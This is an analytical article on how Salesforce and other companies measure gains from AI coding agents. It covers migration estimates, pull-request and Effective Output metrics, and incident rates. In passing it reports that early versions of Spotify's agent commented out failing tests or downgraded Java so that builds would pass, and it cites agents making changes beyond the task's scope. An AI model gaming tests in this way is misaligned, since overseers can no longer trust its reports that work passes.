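Some of the unknowns could make the reduction larger. If the 13 days include weekends, they contain nine or ten working days. Five people would then have used 45 to 50 person-days, about a fifth of the 231. The engineers may also have spent part of each day on other things while the loops ran.

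Press coverage blurred the difference between person-days and days. The Decoder used "person-days" in the body of its article, but wrote "231-day migration" in the headline and "an original estimate of 231 days" in the key points. A reader would think that a project expected to take most of a year had finished in under two weeks. The word "original" also implies that someone made the estimate before the project began, but Salesforce wrote only that this kind of task would take about that much work.

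### When the clock started and stopped

The size of the reduction depends heavily on whether the 13 days include writing the rules. Anthropic advises teams to "front-load the human hours", because people spend most of their time on the rulebook and on testing it with a small trial migration. If the Commerce team did this before day one, the 13 days leave out what may have been the largest share of the human work. If three engineers spent two working weeks preparing, for example, they would have added 30 person-days to the 39 in the table, and the reduction would fall from 5.9-fold to 3.3-fold. But the team could reuse some of that preparation in its next migration, so it would be unfair to count all of it toward this one.

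Salesforce also did not say in May whether the 13 days, or the seven person-days per endpoint, include the time people spent reviewing the pull requests.

It is also unclear whether the 13 days ended when the agents finished the code, when the team merged the last pull request, or when customers' requests began going to the new endpoints. With a live shop, engineers would normally want to move traffic over gradually and watch for trouble, which can easily take longer than writing the code. If the manual estimate of seven days per endpoint includes that step and the 13 days don't, the two figures cover different amounts of work.

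Salesforce also did not explain how it arrived at its estimate of seven days per endpoint. Engineers get faster with repetition, and a team working by hand could have used its first few endpoints as templates, as the agents did. If this had brought the average down to four days, the job would have taken 132 person-days, and three people using agents would have cut the effort 3.4-fold. Nothing in the May post can confirm the estimate, because nobody migrated the 33 endpoints by hand, though it may well be honest and based on similar projects.

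Salesforce published no count of defects later found in these endpoints, so the only evidence of quality for this project is the test coverage, which applies to the largest pull request.

### Why full coverage is not enough

Coverage also counts only code that exists. If an agent forgot about expired baskets, no line would deal with them, and the score could still be 100%. A line can also work for one input and fail for another. A test with a basket in dollars might run every line that handles prices, but the same code could still get a price wrong in Japanese yen, which has no cents.

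Agents sometimes interfere with the tests as well. Two Spotify engineers said early versions of their company's agent had commented out failing tests, or switched to an older version of Java, to get a build to pass, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). Nothing suggests that this happened at Salesforce, but it is a good reason to ask how an agent reached a perfect score.

One of Anthropic's own migrations had a stronger check, but faults still got through. The engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines in under two weeks, and Bun's entire test suite passed before the merge. The tests predated the new code, so the agents had not written them to match their own work. Anthropic still counted 19 regressions (faults in things that had worked before) after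 the merge, and its engineers have since fixed them all. Nineteen is not many for a million lines, but even one could matter a lot to a shop owner if it affected the checkout.

Anthropic recommends running the same tests against the old and new versions, and then against deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail. For a different migration, Mike Krieger, co-lead of Anthropic's Labs group, ran seven real-world scenarios through both versions and treated any change in behaviour as a bug. Salesforce could have checked its endpoints similarly, by replaying a few thousand real requests through both versions and comparing the replies. The number of mismatches would have been more informative than the coverage score.

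### Salesforce's 57,000 tests

*Need for AI Speed*, by Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari, gives a fuller account of another Salesforce team's checks. The team converted 57,000 unit tests, which each check one small piece of code, from an outdated framework, xUnit, to a newer one, Jest. It used Salesforce's own tool, Agentforce for Developers, instead of Claude Code. The project took nine months, compared with an estimated six years by hand.

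The account gives no team size either. Converting 57,000 tests in six years means converting about 40 per working day, which one fast engineer might just manage. The six years could therefore refer to effort rather than elapsed time, in which case the eightfold figure has the same flaw as the eighteenfold one.

The team first tried a single, very large prompt, which gave inconsistent results on complicated files. It switched to a chain of agents, with one fixing syntax errors, the next fixing type errors, and so on. The initial conversion covered about 75% of the tests, with a pass rate of roughly 64%. Retries and some manual help raised coverage to 95% and the pass rate to 78%. Engineers had to handle the last 5%, about 2,850 tests, individually.

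The team kept all the original tests and ran them alongside the new ones on every deployment for two months. This caught edge cases that reviewers had missed. Patnaik and colleagues report a final pass rate of 99.9%, but the parallel run is better evidence, because a converted test that checks nothing will always pass.

A third Salesforce team reported a sixfold reduction in time on a different job, moving thousands of files from an acquired company's application into Salesforce's core system (Dahan, Nachmias and Vaknin, *How AI-Driven Refactoring Cut a 2-Year Legacy Code Migration to 4 Months*).

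### Spotify's scripts and its agent

Spotify is a useful comparison because it had automated many migrations before it used agents. Its Fleet Management system ran scripts that made the same change across thousands of code repositories. According to InfoQ's report on a talk by Spotify's engineers, the scripts cut migration time for 70% of the code from nearly a year to under a week. The other 30% had too many special cases. One script, which updated Java dependencies, had grown to over 20,000 lines.

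Salesforce's baseline has a weakness. Tallapragada compared agents with people doing everything by hand and left out conventional scripts, which can do much of the work in some repetitive migrations. With only 33 endpoints, though, a script might not have been worth writing.

Spotify built an agent called Honk, which runs on Claude, for the changes its scripts couldn't handle. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) put the saving at 60–90% of the time needed to write the code by hand, a 2.5-fold to tenfold reduction. Spotify did not explain how it measured this. Anthropic then stated the claim more strongly. Its *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* gives only the top of the range in the title, though the text says "up to 90%". At its London keynote in 2026, Anthropic put the saving at "over 90%", according to the machine transcript in Sozai's *Code with Claude London 2026*.

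One of Spotify's case studies shows how easily an estimate can be reported as a saving. The company wanted to retire two heavily used datasets, and about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data automatically) read directly from them. Its engineers estimated that moving these pipelines to the new datasets by hand would take ten engineering weeks. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* reports all ten weeks as the saving.

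The real saving must have been smaller. Honk could not look up missing information at the time, so the team had to write tables matching each old field to a new one. Writing these instructions took more time than any other part of the build. Pipelines in two of the three frameworks rarely had unit tests, so their owners had to test the changes by hand. The team gave up on using Honk for the third framework, Scio, because its pipelines varied too much. Honk produced 240 pull requests for the project.

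Spotify has a better baseline for its latest Java migration because the comparison is with work that people actually did. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the migration took three days across its backend services, while earlier ones occupied hundreds of teams for weeks or months. However, Spotify didn't say how many hours of work either took, and one Java upgrade can be much harder than another.

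### Stripe's anecdote and its measured upgrade

The least documented migration is one from Scala to Java at the payments company Stripe, which reportedly took four days against an estimate of ten weeks. The claim appears to come from a story about Scott MacVicar's team at Stripe that Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, told on stage in San Francisco on 6 May 2026. Willison (2026) noted the anecdote in *Live blog* but gave no figures. If the ten weeks are one engineer's effort, they come to 50 person-days. Four engineers working for four days would use 16, about a third as many.

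A month later, when Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5, it reported a bigger success at Stripe. The model took a day to complete a migration across a Ruby codebase of 50 million lines, which Anthropic wrote would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The two-month figure is again an estimate, and Anthropic did not say how long people spent preparing the job or reviewing the result.

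Stripe's own article about upgrading Java reports measured results, though it does not mention the Scala migration. More than 93% of services were using Java 17 within a week of the roll-out starting, and the upgrade system produced over 160 merged pull requests in three months. Stripe's previous upgrades were quarter-long projects that often went unfinished. Most of the credit belongs to conventional software, which maps dependencies and determines which parts are safe to upgrade, while AI agents fix some of the resulting failures. The week excludes the time Stripe spent building the system, just as Salesforce's 13 days may exclude the time spent writing the rules.

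| Migration | Source | Result | Compared with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 API endpoints | Salesforce | 13 days | 231 person-days | Estimate |
| 57,000 unit tests | Patnaik and colleagues | nine months | six years | Estimate |
| Pipelines using two datasets | Spotify | 240 pull requests, no total time given | ten engineering weeks | Estimate |
| Java, backend services | Spotify | three days | weeks or months for hundreds of teams | Past projects, no hours given |
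| Ruby codebase | Anthropic | one day | over two months for a team | Estimate |
| Java 17 | Stripe | over 93% of services in under a week | quarter-long projects, often unfinished | Past projects, no hours given |

None of these companies reported having engineers do a sample of the same migration by hand and record their hours. Salesforce could have done this with fairly little work. At the estimated rate of seven person-days per endpoint, three of its 33 endpoints would have taken 21 person-days, and the team would have learned whether that rate was about right.

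## What the output figures count

The Commerce team's migration also helps test Salesforce's company-wide figures, because the same 33 endpoints could produce very different results depending on how the team packaged them. Salesforce published three measures of output for April 2026 and updated them for July. Each figure in the table is the change from the same month a year earlier.

| Measure | What adds to it | April 2026 | July 2026 |
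|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | A set of code changes joins the shared code | +79% | +88.1% |
| Work items completed per developer | Someone closes a task in the tracking system | +50.8% | +90.5% |
| Effective Output score | A machine-learning model rates a piece of new code | +151.3% | +200.3% |

Salesforce gave the first two figures per developer, but did not say in May or September whether the score is per developer or an organisation-wide total. Hiring would raise a total, but Salesforce had about 15,000 engineers in both 2024 and 2026, so the distinction probably makes little difference. The calculations below treat the score as per developer.

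A rise of 200.3% means the score for July 2026 was about three times that for July 2025. The April and July figures are measured against different months, April 2025 and July 2025. By July 2025, Salesforce had told its teams to use AI tools, so developers may already have been merging more code than in April 2025. Salesforce published percentages without the underlying counts, so outsiders can't work out how much output grew between April and July 2026.

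### Five pull requests or thirty-three

The migration is Salesforce's best example of agent productivity, but it added only five pull requests to the company's count. The largest contained 21 endpoints and counted the same as a pull request that corrects one word in an error message. If the team had merged one endpoint at a time, the same code would have counted as 33 pull requests.

An engineer who splits each change into two pull requests doubles the count without writing any more code. Smaller changes are easier to review, but customers get nothing extra from the split. To raise the count 79% by splitting alone, Salesforce's developers would have had to make the average pull request 44% smaller.

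Mistakes also raise the number of merged pull requests. If an agent breaks a sales report on Monday and fixes it on Tuesday, the developer has merged two pull requests, but the report works no better than before. Salesforce has not said whether pull requests from its test-writing agent count towards the developers' average.

Pull requests can also increase without any new coding tool. *EngThrive* (2026), which describes how Microsoft measures engineering work, reports that pull requests per developer at the company rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020. The paper cites this as a warning against relying on any single measure.

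These problems get worse when the measure becomes a target, as Goodhart's law describes. People who expect to be judged by a number tend to find the easiest way to raise it, often without meaning to cheat. A team that took Salesforce's 90-day "exponential productivity" challenge to mean more pull requests could comply just by opening more of them. The challenge accompanied the spring roll-out, so the 90 days probably ended around July. That makes the July figures more vulnerable to this effect than April's.

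In June 2025, the technology chief of another software company set a far more explicit target, telling engineers to double their merged pull requests using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared the pull request counts of 802 developers there before and after they started using AI tools, and found strong evidence that the tools raised them. The load on each reviewer doubled. The researchers caution that the count is only a proxy for productivity, so even a rise caused by the tools doesn't show how much the extra pull requests were worth.

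Tracking many measures gives Salesforce some protection against gaming. In *Engineering Excellence and AI Productivity*, an interview on a podcast run by Salesforce's Heroku division, Shiva Nimmagadda said that Engineering 360, the company's internal data platform, has 15 to 19 measures for a developer and around 180 across the whole development process. Teams had worried that the numbers would determine their performance ratings, and he told them that no single measure defines anyone.

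But a company with 180 measures can choose which ones to publish. Cursor's customer story listed cycle time, the time a change takes to get through development, among the three metrics that mattered most to Salesforce. Neither 2026 post gives a figure for it. Cycle time may have improved as well, or slower reviews may have cancelled out the faster coding.

### Pull requests per work item

Work items are closer to what customers want, because each one usually describes a feature or a fault, but they are just as easy to split. The team could have recorded the migration as one work item, 33, or several for each endpoint. Better record-keeping also raises the count. An engineer who used to fix a small fault without opening a ticket might now have an agent open one, fix the fault and close the ticket.

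Comparing merged pull requests with completed work items gives some idea of what changed. Suppose the average developer merged 20 pull requests and completed 10 work items in April 2025, or two pull requests per item. At Salesforce's growth rates, the figures for April 2026 would be about 36 and 15, or 2.4 per item. With the same starting numbers in July 2025, the figures for July 2026 would be about 38 and 19, or just under two per item. The percentages in the next table do not depend on these invented starting numbers.

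| Ratio | April 2026 | Change from a year earlier | July 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per work item | 1.79 ÷ 1.508 | +19% | 1.881 ÷ 1.905 | −1% |
| Score per pull request | 2.513 ÷ 1.79 | +40% | 3.003 ÷ 1.881 | +60% |
| Score per work item | 2.513 ÷ 1.508 | +67% | 3.003 ÷ 1.905 | +58% |

In April, pull requests had grown faster than work items. Splitting the same work into more pull requests would produce this difference, but so would larger work items that each needed several pull requests. By July, the difference in growth had disappeared. The two measures don't move together, so treating either one as "productivity" will give different results depending on the month.

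Pack's June advice to make work items larger doesn't seem to explain the change. If engineers had followed it by July, the number of completed items should have grown more slowly and the score per item should have risen further. Instead, growth in completed items was much higher in July than in April, and the rise in score per item was smaller. His advice may not have had time to spread. Agents may also have been clearing a backlog of small bugs, which would be useful but little evidence of how quickly Salesforce delivers large features.

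The score per pull request rose by 40% in April and 60% in July. It would have fallen if developers had just split the same work into smaller pull requests. Either the average pull request now contains more work, or the model gives higher scores to the kind of code that agents write.

### Ten raters and seventy commits

The Effective Output score applies to commits, which are sets of changes saved to the project's history in one step. A pull request contains one or more commits. Salesforce wrote in September that a model reviews each commit "the way a panel of senior engineers would", judging its quality, complexity and effort. Salesforce said it developed the score with Stanford University but gave no accuracy figures.

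In a Stanford study that closely fits this description, *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2024) asked three senior engineers and seven managers or executives to judge 70 commits by 18 authors. All ten raters had more than ten years of experience coding in Java. Each answered seven questions about every commit, which produced 4,900 judgments. Two questions asked how many hours the rater would need to write the code, first without and then with debugging and testing. Others asked how difficult the problem was and how easy the code would be to maintain.

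The researchers then built a model to predict the answers from the code. It uses features such as changes to the program's structure, the complexity of its logic, how heavily its parts depend on each other, and the number of lines added, modified or deleted. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, weights the features. The model takes under a second per commit.

| What the raters judged | Reliability of the ten raters' average | Correlation between the model and that average |
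|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Structure (two questions) | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.72 |

In both columns, 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The model predicted effort well and difficulty fairly well. Its correlation of 0.30 for maintainability means the model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the raters' average. Salesforce says its score delivers "expert-level judgment" on quality as well as effort, but the published results don't support that for maintainability, which is a large part of quality.

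The experts also had trouble agreeing on maintainability. The reliability figures are for the average of ten experts' ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard statistical conversion, puts the reliability of a single expert's ratings at about 0.31 for hours including debugging and only 0.10 for maintainability. One senior engineer's opinion of a commit is therefore a poor guide to another's, which is a good argument for using a panel.

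The accuracy test was easier than it looks because the model was tested on commits it had been trained on. The researchers trained it on nine raters' answers, tested it against the tenth's, and repeated this for each rater, but all ten had judged the same 70 commits. The test shows that the model can predict another expert's opinion of familiar code, but Salesforce needs it to judge new code. Testing that would have required leaving whole commits out of the training data.

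Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that using 70 commits in one language limits how far their results apply. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) gives a correlation above 0.85 and reports significant improvements to the model since the paper. In a later talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025), Denisov-Blanch said that the training data now came from millions of evaluations by panels of 10 to 15 experts. Stanford University's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* site lists more than 30 supported languages and frameworks.

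Those changes would answer most of the objections about sample size and language. However, the site lists no paper that tests the newer model, so outsiders don't know whether the group has fixed the problem with familiar commits.

Salesforce very probably uses this model or a version of it. Denisov-Blanch called the metric "effective output" in slides from September 2025, and three months later Salesforce used the same name for a measure it was exploring. Both estimate how a panel of experts would rate each commit. But Salesforce has not identified the model or linked to the paper, and the Stanford site does not mention Salesforce. Salesforce may also have retrained the model on its own code or changed how it combines the ratings, so the published accuracy figures may not apply to its score.

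### Hours of work and value

The Stanford model is best at estimating how long a commit would have taken a person, which is a sensible way to measure output. If an agent finishes in ten minutes what would have taken an engineer two days, the score can reflect two days' work, no matter how few pull requests it takes.

The score does not measure whether the work was worth doing. The emailed sales report from the earlier example would get the same score whether thousands of customers read it every month or nobody ever switched it on. In his slides, Denisov-Blanch separates output, the work engineers produce, from outcomes, the business results of building the right things, and describes his group's research as being about output. In Aviator's *AI and Developer Productivity* (2026), he said that the group usually avoids the word "productivity". Salesforce claimed more for the score in May, when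 it described it as measuring "the true value of code delivered".

Commit size may also affect the score. Raters in the 2024 study had to choose from a fixed scale of one to 89 hours, so ten trivial commits would get at least ten hours in total, even if an engineer could have made all the changes in one hour. Salesforce's estimate of seven person-days per endpoint puts the 21-endpoint pull request at 147 person-days, or nearly 1,200 hours, but no rater could have given it more than 89 hours if it had arrived as one commit. Salesforce may well correct for this. If it doesn't, an agent that commits after every small step could raise the score, much as splitting pull requests raises their count.

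Still, the score can pick up problems that a pull request count would miss. Denisov-Blanch's talk included a case study of a 350-person team at a large enterprise, comparing the four months before it adopted AI with the four months after. Pull requests rose by 14%, but effective output rose by only 1%. Code quality fell by 9%, and rework, meaning changes to recently written code, rose to about two and a half times its earlier level.

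### Code that is longer than it needs to be

The 2024 model learned from commits that predate today's coding agents. Agents may write code differently, and because the experts were asked about hours, this is a problem even if the model reproduces the experts' answers perfectly.

Suppose two versions of the emailed report both arrive at 7 a.m. in each recipient's time zone. An engineer's version takes 30 lines because it uses a date library already in the project. An agent's version takes 90 because the agent wrote its own time-zone conversion and added checks for situations that can't occur. An expert estimating how long each version would take to write will give the second more hours. It would then score higher, although customers receive the same email and Salesforce has three times as much code to maintain.

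There is good evidence that agents write more code than needed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined AI models' working solutions that were longer than the human solution to the same problem. Two AI judges found needlessly wordy code in around 60% of them, changes beyond the scope of the task in 50–65%, and overly defensive code in 20–30%. Many had more than one of these faults. The models' solutions have also been growing.

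Complexity could also raise the score. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that agents tend to write large, single-file programs, and that complexity builds up in a few places as they extend their own work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) associates Cursor with greater long-term complexity in open-source projects. The Stanford model uses complexity as an input, and complicated code generally takes people longer to write. The paper does not publish the model's weights, so a complexity penalty elsewhere in the score may offset any increase.

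The score may also miss differences in quality. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) took tasks that a human and an agent had each solved with code that passed the tests, then had an agent make the same further change to both versions. The change failed more often when it built on the agent's code, with gaps of up to 13.1% in the success rate. Standard measures of complexity and wordiness did not fully explain the difference, which often came from subtle differences in how the code behaved. A model that relies on structural measures would probably have trouble detecting this difference.

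*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests, about nine-tenths of them by five commercial agents and the rest by people, and tracked the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from each other than from humans, so it would be wrong to assume that all agent code should count for less. But Salesforce changed its main agent between the two Aprils, and a change in coding style alone could move the score.

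If agents had written all the code in April 2026, and that code scored 25% too high for what it did, the true rise in Salesforce's score would be 101% instead of 151.3%. If it scored 40% too high, the true rise would match the 79% growth in pull requests. For there to have been no true rise, code with the same function would have had to score two and a half times as much as before. Wordy code alone is unlikely to explain that, so Salesforce's developers very likely did deliver a lot more, but the exact percentage is much less certain than its decimal place suggests.

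The Stanford group's own results are another reason for caution. Denisov-Blanch told Aviator in January 2026 that the median gain from AI was around 10–15%, and that teams that used it well often saw 20–30%. He compared AI users with similar teams and with their own past work, which is stricter than comparing one company with itself a year earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Even so, a 151.3% gain on what appears to be the same kind of score is far enough above that range to need checking.

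### What would settle it

Salesforce has a reasonable reply to much of this, because it warned in December 2025 that lines of code and commit frequency can make AI appear efficient when it is creating new problems. In May it presented Effective Output as a way to measure more than volume. Other companies have the problem Salesforce was trying to avoid. At one organisation, AI-generated code rose from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and an engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) did not know what the extra code was worth. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, criticises several of the industry's largest claims for describing volume instead of value per unit of developer time.

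Salesforce was right to look for something better than a count, but the published Stanford model still uses the number of changed lines as an input, so it reduces the influence of volume without removing it. Besides effective output, Salesforce's December post named low churn, meaning that engineers don't soon have to rewrite new code, and high maintainability. The 2026 results include neither. Stanford's framework pairs the output score with similar checks because a team can produce plenty of output by repeatedly redoing its own work. The easiest improvement would be to publish the share of rework, since the Stanford system already separates it from new code.

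To test the score, Salesforce could show a panel of engineers a random sample of pull requests from April 2025 and April 2026, with the dates and authors removed. The engineers would estimate how long it would take to deliver the same function in the simplest acceptable way, not how long it would take to write the submitted code. If their average estimate also rose by about 40%, the increase in score per pull request would be real. If it stayed flat, the increase would have come from more elaborate code.

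A second test could use pairs of human and agent solutions to the same task, like those in the maintainability study. Two solutions that do the same job equally well should get roughly the same score. University researchers could run this test on the Stanford version of the model, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer them access, but only Salesforce can run it on its own version. The original panel took 14 weeks to rate 70 commits, in batches of 12 to 15, which is a small amount of work for a company with 15,000 engineers.

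## Whether errors fell

More code gives a company more chances to break something, so Salesforce's higher output is good for its customers only if errors don't rise with it. Salesforce says errors fell, but it has published two different figures for the drop, one of nearly half and one of 5%.

### Two versions of one post

In its post of 12 May, Salesforce reported that customer-facing incidents fell by 47.1% and bugs with customer cases by 46.7%, both measured per merged pull request. In a later version of the post, Salesforce replaced both figures with the sentence "Even with the increase in PRs, total incidents dropped by 5%."

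Salesforce's publishing record shows that the per-PR wording was still in place two hours after the post went up. A copy of the new wording was circulating by 30 May, and The Decoder's report on the post also gives the 5% figure. The post later got a new title, *Pioneering the Agentic Shift Within Salesforce Engineering*, which Salesforce used when it linked to the post in September.

Other edits made the post more modest. The heading "Going all in on Claude Code" became "Ramping with Claude Code", and the Agentforce Commerce team became an unnamed product team. The output figures and the 13-day migration did not change. The opening summary also kept the phrase "fewer incidents, and fewer bugs", although the post no longer had a figure for bugs.

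### The same incidents, divided differently

The two incident figures look contradictory, but they agree. Multiplying the new rate per pull request by the growth in pull requests gives the change in the total:

| Measure | Rate per PR (April 2025 = 1) | PRs per developer (April 2025 = 1) | Implied total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing incidents | 0.529 | 1.79 | 0.947 | −5.3% |
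| Bugs with customer cases | 0.533 | 1.79 | 0.954 | −4.6% |

This calculation assumes that the number of developers was stable, because Salesforce published the growth in pull requests per developer and not overall. It also assumes that "customer-facing incidents" in the first version and "total incidents" in the second mean the same thing. Both assumptions are probably right. The number of engineers at Salesforce seems to have changed little, and figures for two different kinds of incident would be unlikely to match this closely. The result for bugs is less certain, since Salesforce never published a total to check it against. If the number of developers had grown by 5%, bugs would not have fallen at all.

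Suppose, using invented counts, that Salesforce merged 100,000 pull requests in April 2025 and had 100 incidents, or one per 1,000 pull requests. A year later it would have merged 179,000 and had about 95 incidents, or 0.53 per 1,000. The rate would have nearly halved, but customers would have experienced almost as many incidents as before. If there had been exactly 100 incidents in both months, the rate would still have fallen by 44%. Nearly all of the 47.1% drop therefore comes from the growth in pull requests.

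The rate of incidents per pull request still matters. At the old rate, 179,000 pull requests would have caused 179 incidents, so an engineering manager could fairly be pleased with 95. Customers also benefit if they get far more features and fixes without more failures. But they can't conclude from the lower rate that Salesforce's products failed them half as often.

### Whether the changes carry the same risk

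The lower rate reflects safer development only if the pull requests of April 2026 were about as large and risky as those of April 2025. Splitting the same work into more pull requests or shifting towards harmless changes would lower the rate without making anything safer. Salesforce's test-writing agent also submits pull requests, and adding a test is very unlikely to cause an outage.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 pull requests in April 2025 changed the product, and the other 20 only added tests or documentation. Suppose also that for every 100 pull requests that month, there were 179 a year later, of which 100 changed the product and 79 did not. Incidents per product change would then have fallen by 24%, about half the published decline.

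Some evidence also suggests that the average change became riskier. Appajodu and Boyapati warned in January that AI-written pull requests often combined server logic, configuration, tests and screens, which made it easier for reviewers to miss how the parts affected each other. If Salesforce's pull requests have kept growing, holding incidents steady was harder than the count suggests. Dividing the implied incident total by the Effective Output score also gives a more favorable result, a 62% fall in incidents per unit of output, but the doubts about the score apply to this figure too.

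Salesforce could settle much of this by publishing the typical size of each month's pull requests and the share of them that changed code customers use.

### One April against another

The number of incidents also varies by chance. If Salesforce normally has 100 a month and they occur independently, about one pair of months in three will differ by 14 or more with no underlying change, so a drop from 100 to 95 would be unremarkable. Salesforce would need roughly 3,000 incidents a month for a 5% fall to stand out clearly from chance, and more if incidents tend to cluster, as they often do. It has published no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the total fell, rose slightly or stayed the same.

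The evidence that the rate fell is much stronger. Even if there were only 100 incidents in the first month and 95 in the second, the fall would be between about 30% and 60% after allowing for chance.

Using April both times avoids seasonal differences, but a bad April 2025 would make any later April look better by comparison. Salesforce has written that an increase in high-severity incidents in 2024 led it to strengthen its operations. If some of those problems lasted into the following spring, the comparison starts from a bad month.

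Neither version of the post gives the severity of the incidents. An outage that locks every customer out for an hour and a settings page that fails for a few minutes could each count as one incident. Whether the total fell by 5% or stayed flat, customers could have lost more working time or less.

Figures from Honeycomb, a much smaller company that sells software for monitoring other software, show why one period is not enough. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024 and 32 in the first quarter of 2026. Pull requests grew to about 2.5 times their earlier level, so incidents per pull request, the measure Salesforce first used, fell by about 31%.

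Honeycomb had 53 incidents in the next quarter, while the number of pull requests stayed roughly level after adjusting for weeks when it froze merging. The rate was now about 15% above the 2024 baseline. Honeycomb concluded that incidents had grown roughly in line with the volume of change. It reported no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database, and credited safeguards that keep a fault in one part of the system from spreading.

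Salesforce's result was better than Honeycomb's if the April figures are typical. Salesforce's September update reported new highs for all three output measures in July but gave no figure for incidents or bugs, so it doesn't show whether the April figures are typical.

### Faults that appear later

A merged pull request does not reach every customer at once. Salesforce releases many new features in its core product three times a year, while fixes and some other products go out much more often. A feature merged in April may not reach most customers until the summer release. Dieken said Salesforce makes more than 200,000 engineering changes a week across 25 regions of Hyperforce, its cloud infrastructure, and needs to roll changes out to those regions in sequence. He did not say how long that takes, and Salesforce has not published a typical time from merge to customer.

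Such delays can make the incident rate look better than it is while output is growing quickly. The May figures divide April's incidents by April's pull requests, but some of those incidents came from code that engineers had merged earlier, when they were merging less.

If every incident appears a month after the merge, and pull requests had reached 1.5 times their old level in March and 1.79 times in April, then dividing April's incidents by March's pull requests gives a 37% fall in incidents per pull request instead of 47%. This assumes little growth in early 2025. A longer delay would make the correction larger.

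More importantly, Salesforce had made Claude Code its main tool only weeks earlier. Many of April's incidents must have come from code written before the switch, so they are weak evidence about the code Claude Code's agents wrote that month.

Some faults also appear only under certain conditions. If the agent's time-zone code for the emailed sales report handled daylight saving incorrectly, a version merged in April could send every report on time all summer and then send them an hour late once the clocks changed. The fault would be missing from April's incident count, even though that month's pull request count included the code.

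### Hotz, Karpathy and Salesforce's safeguards

Critics of coding agents worry most about code that works now but is hard to change later. Less than two weeks after Salesforce's announcement, the programmer George Hotz predicted in *The Eternal Sloptember* that adopting agents would be among the most costly mistakes in the history of software development. He had tried them for six months, including on his own project, tinygrad. He wrote that they made fast progress at first but never quite finished the polishing, and he suspected he could have done the work better and faster himself.

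Hotz expects large organisations, which would include Salesforce, to suffer most. In his view, strong programmers notice and correct bad output, weak ones don't, and agents multiply the weak programmers' output. Big companies also take longer to notice their mistakes. He bases this prediction on his own experience and that of friends and colleagues, not on measurements, but companies like Salesforce could test it.

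Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has since joined Anthropic, supports programming with agents, which makes his criticism more awkward for Salesforce. In January 2026 he complained that models would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten them as soon as he asked, according to The Decoder. That spring he described agents' code as bloated, repetitive and brittle, and said it works "but it's just really gross". In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach pairs the remark with the more hopeful point that nothing fundamental stops AI companies from training models to write cleaner code.

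In May, Salesforce addressed the question of what breaks when a company uses AI this heavily. It said it had built security guardrails and quality standards into the agents' workflow, and that quality "benefits" from speed when engineers apply the tools properly. Elsewhere it has described other safeguards, including automated tests, PRizm's review comments and human approval of pull requests. PRizm also learns from defects and incidents in live services, so similar faults should be easier to catch later.

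Dieken said in December 2025 that AI could analyse a problem in a live system and prepare a fix, but that a person would always have to approve the change. In a May post, Salesforce described agents as managing deployments. The two statements are compatible if people still give final approval, which Salesforce did not specify in the post.

These are sensible protections against faults, but they do less to address Hotz's and Karpathy's criticisms, because code can pass its tests, contain no security hole and still be three times longer than necessary. A reviewer could object to the length, but Salesforce's reviewers already had too much to read. The company also hasn't published a measure of maintainability that would show whether its standards are working.

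### Defects in code that agents wrote

Researchers can test these claims on public code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked merged pull requests in popular open-source projects to see how often they needed fixing. They looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Two people and an AI judge decided whether it repaired the earlier change. A researcher checked 60 cases that the AI judge had classified as fixes and agreed with 54.

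Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a fix, against 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The overall gap is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 pull requests, which is small but could add up quickly at Salesforce's volume. In roughly 70% of cases, the agent that made the original change also made the fix.

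*Not All Agents Are Equal* found that developers reverted, or undid, 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex agent, about half the rate for people. Yet in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes of the five agents. Both studies used the same public dataset, so whether an agent looks better or worse than a person can depend on the measure. Codex may have had few reverts but many fixes because its mistakes were usually small enough to correct without removing the whole change.

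*Not All Agents Are Equal* also found that agents' code was less likely to contain a "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. The odds were 0.63 times those for human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests contained such changes slightly less often than people's, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

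These results don't support the idea that agents' code is full of hidden faults. They also give no reason to expect errors to fall by half.

None of the studies represents Salesforce very well. *Who Finishes the Job?* and *Not All Agents Are Equal* cover late 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than in 2026. Only 63 of the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for a full 30 days came from Claude Code, and two of those needed a fix. Open-source projects also check agents' work less strictly than Salesforce, which requires human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

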